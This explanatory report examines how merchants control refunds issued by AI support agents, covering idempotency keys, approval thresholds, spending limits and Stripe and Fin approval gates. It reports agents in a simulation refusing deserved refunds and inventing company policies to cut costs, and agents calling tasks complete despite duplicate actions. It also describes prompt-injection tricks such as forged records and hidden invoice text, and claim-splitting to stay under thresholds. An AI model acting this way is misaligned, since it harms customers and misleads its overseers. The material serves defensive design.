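The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request count only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the process. The merchant's software generates a long random string as the key and sends it with the refund request. Stripe stores the outcome under that key. If the software retries with the same key, Stripe returns the stored outcome instead of making a second refund. If the amount has changed, Stripe returns an error. In the version of its interface that the refund guide uses, Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and a retry after that counts as a new request. If a refund appeared to fail on Friday and the shop retried it on Monday, the shop could therefore still pay twice.

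The software also has to detect when two requests are for the same refund. In its guide to store credit, Stripe advises against building the key from the invoice number and the amount. If a second lamp from the hotel's order were also broken, a key made that way would match the first one, and the hotel wouldn't get its second $50. Creating a new key for every tool call could instead pay the same refund twice, because a model that gets a timeout error may write another `issue_refund` call, which would carry a new key. The shop can avoid both errors by creating a key when it first accepts a refund and storing it with the ticket.

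*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines idempotency keys with software that sits between the agent and its tools. After an unclear response, the software looks for the intended result and retries only if it is missing. In simulated tasks with one small model, this significantly reduced duplicates while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The key includes the time, rounded to an interval, so the merchant can deliberately repeat an identical payment later. However, a model that repeats its call just after the interval ends will also get a new key.

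Checking without keys often works, but it has a limit that better models can't remove. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models over 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and other work. Li's refund tool could not pay twice, so the duplicates were other actions, such as a second email or support ticket.

When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, compared with 18 percent for weaker models. The strongest models checked the records, found the action, and stopped. But when the original request was still on its way, they made duplicates in 56 percent of runs.

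Li proves that checking cannot solve this second problem. Whether a request never reached the service or is merely slow, the agent gets a timeout and finds nothing in the records. An agent that always completes its task has to retry a lost request eventually, say within *T* minutes. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it will also retry a slow request within *T* minutes. If the original request takes longer than that to go through and appear in the records, the action happens twice. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In one set of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even an hour of waiting prevented fewer duplicates than keys did.

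When Li offered keys for every action that changes something, the agents used them in 98 percent of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second, so a merchant is safer if ordinary software, rather than the agent, attaches the key. Agents reported their task as completed in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate.

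Idempotency keys cannot prevent a second payment from somebody else. If a customer paid by direct debit, her bank may return the money after a complaint while the shop is also refunding her. Stripe warns that she may then receive two credits for one purchase.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Some agents wrongly pay or refuse refunds even when nobody has tried to deceive them. The best-known tests of this are tau-bench, which the software company Sierra introduced in 2024, and its successors. An agent receives a shop's or airline's policy and a set of tools, then deals with a customer simulated by another model. The test compares the company's final database with what it should contain, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it handled the conversation well.

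Tau-bench also measures consistency, by repeating each task and counting how many tasks the agent gets right every time. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and it got fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks right in all eight attempts. Current models are far stronger, but a shop still needs to know how often its agent will fail on the same kind of ticket. If an agent handled 99 percent of Tarn Lamps' refund requests correctly, it would get about one a day wrong, which would typically cost the shop at most $50. The shop should worry more about one error that recurs on many tickets than about scattered errors like these.

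Agents can also refuse refunds that customers deserve. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with the AI safety company Andon Labs. They gave 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. Each started with $500 and instructions to maximise profit. The researchers gave no instructions about breaking rules.

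Some agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal product variation. Others invented company policies to avoid processing returns. The simulation also charged each business for the text its agent generated, including its reasoning, so thinking carefully about a $2 refund was expensive. Over time, agents went from weighing refund requests to dismissing most of them, often without looking at the details. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate because the agents connected it to profit in their reasoning logs.

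Few merchants would tell a support agent only to maximise profit, and the companies behind these models have since released stronger ones. But a merchant might create a similar incentive, for instance by rewarding an agent for keeping refund costs down. Requiring approval for refunds would not catch those the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal creates no payment to review. The customer notices immediately, but the shop may learn of the refusal only when she complains or asks her bank to reverse the charge.

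### Who bears the loss

When a merchant's agent pays a customer too much, the merchant loses its own money and has to ask the customer to return it. The merchant may also have to pay when the agent gives a customer false information.

In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small claims tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or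 a chatbot.

The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the sum was small. Still, a merchant would be unwise to assume it can refuse to keep its agent's promises. If Tarn Lamps' agent told Nora she had 60 days to claim a refund, the shop might have to honour that deadline. Requiring a manager to approve every refund before payment would not prevent this, because the agent can make a promise in an ordinary reply without calling the refund tool.

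Soltes suggests that the simplest answer within a company may be to hold managers responsible for the agents they oversee, on the assumption that the managers actually supervise them. He adds that requiring a person to be involved in every decision removes much of the promised efficiency.

The law is less settled for personal agents. Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, describes a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner never sees the invoice or approves the payment.

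British rules offer two ways to get such money back, and neither fits this case well. Banks must promptly reimburse payments that the customer did not authorise. But a customer can consent in advance without approving each payment, and the owner had authorised the agent to pay invoices, so the bank could argue that this payment was authorised. Abbasova questions whether permission to pay an invoice also covers a payment that the agent made because of malicious instructions in the invoice.

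Since October 2024, Britain has also required reimbursement when fraudsters trick customers into sending money themselves. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. However, it defines the fraud as deceiving a consumer, and it is unclear from the rules whether this includes cases like Abbasova's example, where the fraudster deceived only software.

Banks may have to pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong. In September, six of them, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, warned that shopping agents were developing faster than consumer protections. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports their finding that customers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to contact when something goes wrong. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, and they want more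 openness about how agents make decisions. None of the proposals Reuters lists would settle who pays.

Even with a clear rule, it may be hard to establish what the customer allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If Nora told her agent to spend no more than $50 and it spent $500, her bank's records might show only the $500.

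## Which refunds should wait for a person

Tarn Lamps gets about 100 refund requests a day, most of them for $50 and most from customers like Nora Beck who deserve the money. If the support manager approved every refund herself, she would spend nearly all her effort agreeing with the agent. Those customers would also wait for her, including the ones who wrote at midnight. The shop has to choose which requests justify the delay.

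### Published advice on high-risk actions

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling a customer's order, authorising a large refund or making a payment. The guide also suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Software can then pause before a high-risk call or pass the case to a person.

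Tarn Lamps would rate its three lookup tools as low risk and `issue_refund` as high risk. These ratings don't help much in deciding which refunds should wait for a person, because all the shop's refunds go through `issue_refund` and the guide doesn't define a large refund. The guide even gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions.

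OpenAI would keep a person involved until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. A merchant shouldn't base that confidence on honest tickets alone. Handling 10,000 of them correctly shows that an agent can apply the refund policy, but not how it would treat the café owner's forged courier record.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* also recommends human approval for high-impact actions. It belongs to a security community's list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and covers the damage an application can do when its model's output is wrong or manipulated. OWASP traces the problem to unnecessary tools, unnecessary permissions and too much autonomy. Human approval limits autonomy, but removing a tool can make approval unnecessary. If the shop's agent has no way to send money to a new card, nobody has to review such requests.

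OWASP also recommends that the software carrying out an action check whether the action is allowed, rather than relying on the model to decide. An instruction telling the agent to consult the manager about large refunds is not an approval gate, because text in a ticket could convince the model that the manager had already agreed.

Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition in September, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, put it third and called it the risk on which expert opinion and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. According to the security company Citadelo, the recommended protections have changed little and still include human approval.

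### A rule for a single refund

Neither OpenAI nor OWASP gives a figure, but a merchant can work one out by comparing what a review saves with what it costs.

Suppose a proposed refund is wrong with probability *p*, and the shop would permanently lose *L* by paying it if it is wrong. If the manager's review catches a wrong refund with probability *d*, reviewing this one saves *p* · *d* · *L* on average.

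Each review costs *c* in her time and the customer's wait. She will also sometimes refuse a customer who deserves the money. The chance that a refund is proper is 1 − *p*, she refuses a proper refund with probability *f*, and each such refusal does harm *H*, such as a second ticket or a lost customer. The shop should send her the refund when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *H*

Dividing both sides by *p* · *d* gives the smallest loss worth reviewing:

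*L* > [*c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *H*] / (*p* · *d*)

As an example, let *p* be 1 percent, *c* $2 and *H* $5. These three figures are invented, and a real shop would have to estimate its own. Figures for *d* and *f* come from an 80-person experiment on approval prompts that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe. With a conventional prompt, which gives a short description of the action, participants refused 45 percent of unsafe requests and 8.3 percent of legitimate ones. The threshold is then

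(2 + 0.99 × 0.083 × 5) / (0.01 × 0.45) ≈ $536

The best prompt in the experiment also showed the user's original instructions and the events that led to the request. With it, participants refused 75.8 percent of unsafe requests and 14.2 percent of legitimate ones, which lowers the threshold to about $357.

Tarn Lamps' largest usual order is ten lamps for $500. With the conventional prompt, the shop would let the agent refund even an order of that size automatically, because the manager would miss too many wrong refunds for her review to be worth the time. With the fuller prompt, a $500 refund should wait for her approval, but Nora's $50 refund should not.

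The fuller prompt takes longer to read. The median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 for the conventional one. If the manager's time costs $30 an hour, the extra 16.9 seconds cost about 14 cents per decision, which would raise the threshold from $357 to about $375.

Other changes matter much more:

| Change to the example | Threshold, conventional prompt | Threshold, fuller prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
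| None | $536 | $357 |
| 2% of refunds are wrong | $267 | $178 |
| 10% of refunds are wrong | $53 | $35 |
| Refusing a proper refund costs $50 | $1,357 | $1,191 |

A merchant rarely knows *p* well enough to choose between the first two rows. The vendor of the support agent Fin uses $100 as its example threshold. With the conventional prompt and the same *c* and *H*, a $100 threshold would make sense if about 5 percent of refunds were wrong.

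*d* is also uncertain, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. A manager who sees one bad refund in a hundred may be less alert. If she caught only 20 percent of them, the threshold with the conventional prompt would rise to about $1,200. A high threshold can therefore result from poor review, so it doesn't by itself show that refunds below it are safe.

*L* is the loss after any recovery, so it depends on the kind of action. If Tarn Lamps could cancel 80 percent of mistaken store credit before customers spent it, *L* would be a fifth of the credit. With the conventional prompt, a credit would then have to reach about $2,700 to justify a review. For a payout to a stranger, *L* would usually be the full amount paid.

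### When the attacker stays below the threshold

An attacker can choose how much to ask for, but the calculation treats *p* as a fixed property of refunds, like the share of lamps that break in the post.

Suppose the shop holds refunds above $357 for approval. The café owner with ten intact lamps reports that seven arrived cracked, and the agent refunds $350. A week later he writes that he opened the remaining boxes and found three more cracked lamps, and the agent refunds $150. Stripe accepts both refunds because together they don't exceed the original charge. He has avoided the approval step and received $500 by sending one extra email.

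He might learn the threshold from the agent itself. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose instructions include a limit of $5,000 a day for each user. Anyone who gets the chatbot to reveal them can plan around the limit. Tarn Lamps can keep its threshold out of the agent's instructions, since only the approval software needs the number. A customer can still find it by trying different amounts, because small refunds get a reply within seconds and large ones wait until the manager is at her desk.

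Once attackers know the threshold, wrong refunds cluster just below it, so *p* depends on the threshold that the merchant used *p* to set. With the fuller prompt, a $350 refund becomes worth reviewing when *p* passes about 1.02 percent, so a few attackers would be enough to make $357 the wrong threshold. If the shop lowers it to $300, the café owner can stay below the new threshold by claiming for six lamps at a time.

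Lowering the threshold still helps somewhat, because an attacker then needs more requests to take the same amount. At $50 a refund, however, review with the fuller prompt saves more than it costs only if at least about 7 percent of refunds are wrong. A shop that holds every refund loses most of the benefit of having an agent.

Random review avoids some of this. If the manager also sees a random one in 20 of the refunds below the threshold, she reviews about five of them on an ordinary day, at a total cost of about $12 on the figures for the conventional prompt. In the earlier forum attack, with 10 undeserved refunds an hour, each refund would have a 5 percent chance of reaching her, and she would have a 45 percent chance of catching each one she saw. On average she would catch the first after about 44 refunds, when the shop had lost about $2,200, compared with $12,000 if nobody noticed for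 a day.

That estimate assumes that her judgements are independent, but if the forum's story is convincing, she may believe it every time. The sample would still give the shop some evidence about *p*. Without it, the shop would have to rely on guesses and later complaints.

### Limits on the total

Cumulative limits cap the total value or number of actions over a period. They work even if every refund looks proper. When the total reaches the limit, software can hold further refunds for the manager instead of refusing them, so honest customers wait but still get their money.

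The shop could catch the café owner's second claim by applying its $357 threshold to each customer's total refunds over the past 90 days. The first $350 would still go out automatically, but the claim for three more lamps would have to wait. The shop should track this total by payment card and delivery address as well as by account, because opening a new account is free. A hotel that orders every month may need a higher limit than a household.

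The forum attack gets past this limit because each customer claims only $50. Stopping it requires a limit on the total the agent can refund. If the shop runs several copies of the agent, it also needs a limit on their combined refunds, because five copies with a limit of $2,000 each could pay out $10,000.

Suppose Tarn Lamps lets its agents refund up to $6,000 a day without approval, and the count resets at midnight. Ordinary refunds come to about $5,000 a day. If the forum attack began at midnight and added 10 undeserved refunds an hour, the shop would reach the limit after about eight and a half hours. By then it would have lost about $4,200, and the manager would find a queue of held refunds.

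The slower attack from the last section, one undeserved refund an hour, adds only $1,200 a day. Total refunds would reach the daily limit late in the evening, if at all, and the attack would go unnoticed on a day with few honest refunds. A limit over a longer period works better because random variation is a smaller share of a larger total. If customers' requests are independent, the number of refunds typically varies by about 10 around a daily average of 100, but by only about 55 around a 30-day average of 3,000. The shop could therefore set a 30-day limit just 5 percent above normal, at $157,500, and seldom reach it by chance. A bad batch of lamps could still push honest refunds over the limit, but the manager would probably want to know about that too.

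The shop's loss depends heavily on how it counts the 30 days. If the total resets on the first of each month and the attack starts that day, the shop reaches the limit after about 25 days and loses about $30,000. If the software always counts the previous 30 days, the total is already near $150,000 when the attack begins, so the shop reaches the limit in about six days and loses $7,500.

The model can't keep these totals, because it starts each ticket with a fresh context. Ordinary software has to keep them and reserve each refund's amount before sending the money. Otherwise two copies of the agent could each read a daily total of $5,940, issue a $50 refund, and together exceed the limit.

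Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits of this kind, including caps on the rate of requests and on spending, for actions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together. OWASP says that limiting the rate of actions doesn't prevent excessive agency, but reduces the damage and gives people more time to notice it. An attacker can also exploit the limits by using up the day's $6,000, which delays every honest refund for the rest of the day.

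### Other reasons to hold a refund

Amounts and totals are weak evidence of whether a customer deserves the money. The shop can use other triggers to separate out requests that are more likely to be wrong or harder to undo, then apply the formula to each group with its own *p* and *L*.

| Reason to hold the action | Example it would stop | Example it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | $500 for ten intact lamps | $350 for seven lamps, then $150 for three |
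| High total or rate | 240 claims copied from a forum | One false claim for $50 |
| New payee | A payout to a stranger's account | An undeserved refund to the buyer's own card |
| Hard to reverse | A payout to a card | Store credit that the customer spends the same day |
| Exception to policy | A refund 45 days after delivery | A false report of a crack after five days |
| Outside text supplied a key fact | A delivery date from the customer's own attachment | A false date already in the shop's records |

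A new payee matters most when the original payment doesn't determine where the money goes. Tarn Lamps' ordinary refunds all go back to the card that paid, so this trigger would almost never hold one, but it would hold every first payment to a supplier. Based on the figures in the earlier table, if a tenth of the payments to new payees were wrong, even a $50 payment would be worth reviewing with the fuller prompt.

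Personal agents depend on this trigger more. The stranger who posed as Tarn Lamps asked Nora's agent for an ordinary amount, but to an account it had never paid. Nora loses this protection if she can give the agent permanent permission to pay. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, warn that clicks on "always allow" keep adding to what an agent may do, and that nothing later removes those permissions. A permission to pay Tarn Lamps should therefore specify the shop's account and expire.

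Payouts are harder to reverse than store credit, which is a good reason to treat them more strictly. But reversibility is little help in deciding which card refunds to hold for approval, because nearly all of them are hard to reverse after a short time. If Tarn Lamps held every refund that was hard to reverse, the manager would be back to reading 100 requests a day.

Holding only policy exceptions for the manager is more selective. These are refunds after the 30-day limit, refunds for reasons other than damage, and second refunds on the same order. The shop's own code has to identify them. If the model does it instead, the café owner's forged courier record makes his late claim look ordinary, and the manager never sees it, whereas code that reads the true delivery date would hold the claim.

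Repeated failure is another possible trigger. OpenAI's guide recommends handing over to a person when an agent exceeds a set number of retries, for example because it still doesn't understand what the customer wants. Counting failures could also reveal an attacker. If the 20th version of a planted instruction works, the agent has already refused 19, so the shop could hold any refund that follows several refusals to the same customer.

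Each new trigger adds to the manager's queue. Huang and Zhou warn that people approve prompts by reflex when they see too many, and that irreversible damage gets through when they see too few. They suggest having software check every action against rules in a fixed order. It first blocks whatever the merchant never allows, then runs what the merchant has declared low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. At Tarn Lamps, the software might block refunds to a different card and run refunds of up to $50 for breakage within 30 days, if they fit within the cumulative limits. A request that nobody had planned for would then wait for the manager, whereas an amount threshold alone would let it through if it was small.

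### When the customer's words justify the refund

Outside text influences almost every refund in customer support, as the emails from Nora and the café owner did theirs. A merchant who held every such refund to guard against prompt injection would therefore hold almost all of them.

The shop can better tell which refunds should wait for a person by checking whether outside text supplied the amount, the payee or the justification. The amount of Nora's refund came from the order record, and the payee was the card used for the order. Her email supplied only the justification, that the shade was cracked, and the shop's policy is to accept the customer's word for that.

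The café owner's attachment, by contrast, supplied the delivery date that made his late claim look valid. Checking where the justification came from would also have held the $3,612.59 refund in Liu and colleagues' test, because that refund relied on a planted claim about an earlier one.

Tarn Lamps could therefore list the facts it lets customers supply. The list would include damage to a lamp, but not delivery dates, the status of earlier refunds or whether a manager has agreed. A refund that depended on the customer's word for any of the last three would wait for a person.

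Software can easily check amounts and payees by comparing them with the order. Justifications are harder to check, because the software has to determine which text the model relied on, and a deceived model may describe its own reasons wrongly. A partial solution is to make the model choose from a few permitted reasons, each tied to facts that code looks up. If the model chooses "arrived broken" for order 1077, the code finds that delivery was 45 days ago, past the 30-day limit, and holds the refund. But if a command planted in the retrieved text takes effect within the 30 days, the model could choose "arrived broken" even though the customer never reported damage, so the code would also have to confirm that such a report exists.

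Few companies seem to have tried labelling text by how far an agent should trust it. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked people to approve actions while the agent worked, but none offered trust labels on data. Eight academic papers in their survey had proposed such labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the fact that users would have to think about where each piece of data came from, which doesn't come naturally. The products they discuss include coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, so support software may differ.

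A shop has an easier job than those users because its programmers can label each field once. They can mark the courier's delivery date as trusted and the delivery notes as customer text, so the manager doesn't have to think about labels.

### How often to interrupt a longer task

Refunds at Tarn Lamps take only a few steps, so the obvious place for a check is just before the payment. A personal agent may take dozens of steps, and its user might want to check earlier. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for timing these checks.

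In an initial observational study, eight people supervised agents. When something had gone wrong, they usually noticed the wrong result, searched the history for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work. More frequent checks leave fewer steps to search and redo, but each check takes time.

The model takes as inputs the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time a person needs for each kind of work. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the expected total time. In one example, the agent has five steps with success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the first step is known to be correct, the best plan is to check after the second, third and last steps.

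Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average task time by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. With the schedule, tasks took about 29 percent less time when the mistake came early, about 2 percent less when it came in the middle, and 4.5 percent more when it came late.

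The agents in the test were much less reliable than a merchant would accept for refunds. In the shopping task, the agent had an 87.5 percent chance of getting each of eight steps right, so it would complete the task correctly only about a third of the time. With a more reliable agent, the same model would usually lead to fewer checks.

Using such a schedule as protection against attack would be a mistake, because the model behind it minimises the time people spend on the agent's errors. Its success rates stay the same whatever the schedule, whereas an attacker can wait for a stretch without checks. It also counts a mistake as time spent redoing the work, but redoing a payment doesn't bring back the money. And payments tend to come late in a task, where the extra checks in the experiment added time instead of saving it.

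Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out financial loss and irreversible harm. They propose studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is estimated to be. With such a check, Nora's agent would have to ask her before paying the stranger's account, even if it had paid her last hundred bills correctly.

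## How a refund is paused, approved and resumed

On a Friday evening, a hotel that paid Tarn Lamps $500 for ten lamps reports that eight arrived broken. The agent reads the order and the policy and writes an `issue_refund` call for $400. That is above the shop's $357 threshold, so the refund has to wait for the support manager, who has gone home until Monday.

### The life of a held refund

So far the agent has only proposed the refund. The approval gate now holds it by storing the complete call and sending nothing to the payment company. The manager can then decide on the call the model wrote on Friday, even though running the model again on Monday might produce a different one. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers building agents on its network, describes a gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

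On Monday the gate shows the manager the request. Cloudflare advises showing exactly what the action will do, including all its details, so she should see the order number, the $400 and the card that will receive it. She can approve the refund, deny it, or let the request expire. If she approves, software sends the refund to the payment company and logs the result.

At each stage, the shop has to be careful about what it tells the model and the customer.

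| State | What has happened | What the software tells the model | What the customer hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has written the call | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Held | The gate has stored the call | The refund is waiting, so do not repeat the call | An employee is checking the request and will reply by a stated time |
| Shown | The manager has opened the request | Nothing new | Nothing new |
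| Approved | The manager has agreed, but no money has moved | The payment is still in progress | Nothing new |
| Denied | The manager has refused | The refusal and the reason for it | The shop's decision and how to challenge it |
| Expired | Nobody answered in time | No decision, so stop and pass the ticket on | The review is late and a person will take over |
| Executed | The payment company has made the refund | The refund succeeded | The amount and when to expect it |
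| Logged | The software has saved the request, the decision and the result | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The message at the "held" stage needs the most care. An agent that usually ends a ticket by announcing a refund may announce this one before it is approved, and after the Air Canada ruling a shop should not assume it can withdraw that promise. Tarn Lamps could have its software send a fixed message instead of letting the model write one. An attacker would learn from the message that he had crossed a threshold, but he could work that out from the delay anyway.

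The model may also retry a refund after the manager refuses it. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, a guide to a popular toolkit for building agents, suggests instructing the model not to. The instruction doesn't guarantee this, though, and the model might propose refunding the hotel $350 instead, which is below the threshold and wouldn't need approval. The shop's code should therefore hold every further refund on an order once the manager has refused one.

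A refund request that nobody answers should never count as approved. In Cloudflare's sample code, a request that times out produces an error, and the programmer chooses whether to reject or escalate the request. Another sample sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates after 24. At Tarn Lamps, a request from Friday evening would escalate on Saturday, so the shop would need either someone on duty at weekends or a timer that pauses outside office hours.

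The sample log in the same guide records who made the decision, what they decided, when and why. It accepts only "approved" or "rejected" as a decision, so a shop that copied it would have no record of requests that nobody answered. It also identifies the request by a number without storing the amount. Tarn Lamps should save the full call with the decision, or it may be unable to prove what the manager agreed to.

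### Stripe's two-party approvals

Tarn Lamps could build such a gate, but its payment company, Stripe, already offers one. As of December 2026, Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how a merchant can require a second party's approval before Stripe carries out a sensitive action.

When a merchant creates a restricted key, Stripe asks what it is for, and one answer tags it as an agent's key. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a tagged key works like other restricted keys, except that approval rules apply to it automatically. Stripe supplies default rules when the merchant creates its first agent key. They cover refunds, subscription cancellations, payouts, currency conversions, and what Stripe calls outbound payments and outbound transfers.

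The default list gives no minimum amount for refunds, so Tarn Lamps' manager would probably begin with about 100 requests a day in her queue. She can reduce that by adding conditions, of which Stripe describes three kinds:

- An amount condition holds a refund only above a set value, such as $357.
- An actor condition applies the rule to agent keys or to members of staff.
- A rate condition holds actions once the number of requests in a given period passes a limit.

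The rate condition counts requests rather than dollars. The $6,000 daily limit from the last section equals 120 refunds of $50, so a limit of 120 requests a day would stop the forum attack at about the same point. But the request limit would count a $500 refund as one request, just like Nora's.

The merchant also chooses whether the rule pauses the action until a reviewer decides ("Require approval") or rejects it outright ("Block"). Tarn Lamps might block payouts, since its support agent has no reason to make any. Only one active rule can apply to a given action, so the shop would have to join its amount and rate conditions with "or" in a single refund rule.

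Several of the triggers in the last section depend on facts that Stripe doesn't have, such as the delivery date, which is in the shop's records. A $300 claim made 45 days after delivery would pass the amount condition, so the shop's own software would have to hold it.

When the agent's software sends the hotel's $400 refund, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and creates an approval request. A model that treats this as an ordinary failure might retry, leaving the manager with two requests for one refund. Stripe would reject a second $400 refund on a $500 order because the two would exceed the order total. But if the shop had set a lower approval threshold and the hotel were owed $200, both refunds would fit within the total. The software should replace the error with "waiting for approval" before passing it to the model.

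The manager can answer in Stripe's web dashboard or its phone app. Stripe emails only the reviewers the merchant named individually. If Tarn Lamps assigned the task to everyone with a certain role, somebody would have to remember to check the queue.

If she approves the refund, Stripe completes it without another call from the agent. If she denies it, no refund is issued. A request that nobody approves expires after 14 days. That is a long time for a hotel to wait for $400, so the shop should set its own earlier deadline.

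Because the decision may come days after the call, Stripe reports it through events, which are messages that a merchant's software can listen for. Approval and success are separate events, and an approved refund can still fail. The $400 refund would fail, for instance, if an employee had refunded the hotel by hand over the weekend and the approved amount took total refunds above the original charge. The agent should promise the money only after the success event.

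Stripe's security history records each new request, approval, denial and rule change. Its list of logged events doesn't include expiry or the final outcome, so the shop should save those itself.

### Who can change Stripe's rules

Anyone who can edit the approval rules can remove the approval requirement for refunds. By default, Stripe lets only administrators create or edit these rules. A merchant can also require approval for creating, changing or deleting a rule, so that one administrator can't switch off the refund rule alone.

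A merchant should also require approval for inviting new administrators. Otherwise a dishonest administrator could invite an accomplice who would approve any request the administrator made. Stripe lets merchants require approval for these invitations and for changes to their bank account.

No user can approve their own request. If Tarn Lamps applied its refund rule to staff as well as agents, the manager's own $400 refunds would need a colleague's approval. Someone who runs a shop alone has no colleague to ask, so on accounts with one user Stripe accepts only rules limited to agent keys. Stripe treats the agent's key as a separate party, so the owner can still approve what her agent proposes.

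The tag matters most for payouts, because Stripe can hold a payout only when it comes from an agent key. Since December, Stripe's connection for agents has rejected restricted keys without the tag. That requirement doesn't apply to Tarn Lamps' software, which sends refunds to Stripe directly. A programmer who gave the agent an ordinary restricted key would lose the default rules, perhaps without noticing.

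The defaults also leave out store credit and credit notes, though a merchant can add rules for both. A rule for credit notes is probably worth adding, since a credit note on a paid invoice can lead to a refund.

An agent can also connect through an employee's login instead of a key. In that case, Stripe asks that employee to confirm certain actions, including refunds. The agent gives her a link, and she reviews the details in the dashboard. If she approves, the agent receives a token, a code that lets the action through. She then has to tell the agent to try again. The request expires after 24 hours if she does nothing.

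This confirmation protects the employee from her agent, but it involves no second person. It also covers fewer actions than the default rules for agent keys. Those rules hold a subscription cancellation for approval, while a cancellation made through a login needs no confirmation.

### An outsider's claim in the justification

The requester can attach a justification for the reviewer, and Stripe lets software do this automatically. Stripe's example is a single line about a customer support request. In practice, an agent would write this line from the ticket, so it can include an outsider's false claim.

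If the agent had believed the café owner's forged courier record, it might have written in its justification for his $500 refund that ten lamps arrived cracked in a replacement delivery last week. The manager would read his story in the agent's neutral wording, without the email or attachment that might have made her suspicious. She might also assume the agent had checked the story, when it had only repeated what it read.

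A merchant can tell the agent what a justification should contain. Tarn Lamps could ask it to separate the customer's claims from the shop's records, but a deceived model may list a false claim as a record. Code that displays the delivery date from the order next to the customer's email is more reliable. Even with good information, people approve some bad requests, as they did in the experiment behind the $357 threshold.

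### A pause inside a support procedure

Fin could already hand a large refund to an employee and leave the conversation. According to Fin's *Procedures* (2026), a feature released in May also lets it pause, get a decision and carry on. A merchant writes a procedure for Fin largely in ordinary language and adds the pause as one of its steps. Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures* lists approval of refunds above a threshold as one use.

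Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes how Fin pauses and resumes. Before pausing, Fin can send the customer a message the merchant has prepared, such as that it needs to check with a colleague. An employee then sees a card in the shop's inbox or in the workplace chat program Slack. The card shows the merchant's question, such as whether to refund $400, and any data that earlier steps fetched. Fin resumes once the employee fills in the fields the merchant has defined, such as a yes or no and a reason. The employee can also take over the conversation, which stops Fin.

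While Fin waits, it doesn't reply to the customer, even if the customer writes again. The merchant must set a time limit and can pause it outside office hours, so the hotel's request doesn't have to expire before Monday. If nobody answers in time, the procedure ends, Fin sends a prepared message, and the conversation passes to a person, a team or another automated workflow. Fin's timeout therefore usually puts someone in charge of the ticket, whereas with Stripe an expired request leaves the refund unpaid and the shop has to find out what happened to the ticket.

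The pause only collects an answer, so the merchant has to make the refund depend on it. Perrott explains that the procedure needs a step that reads the answer and a condition that sends Fin down one path for yes and another for no. Without the reading step, later steps cannot use the answer. If a merchant left both out, the procedure could continue to the refund even after a manager clicked "no".

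The answer also doesn't have to identify a particular refund. Intercom's *Procedures*, a technical reference, requires the reply to contain the identifier of the paused step and a value for each field. Unless the merchant adds fields for the amount or payee, a "yes" approves whatever the procedure does next. When several employees see the same request, the first answer counts, so a hasty approval stands even if a colleague who checked more carefully refuses a minute later.

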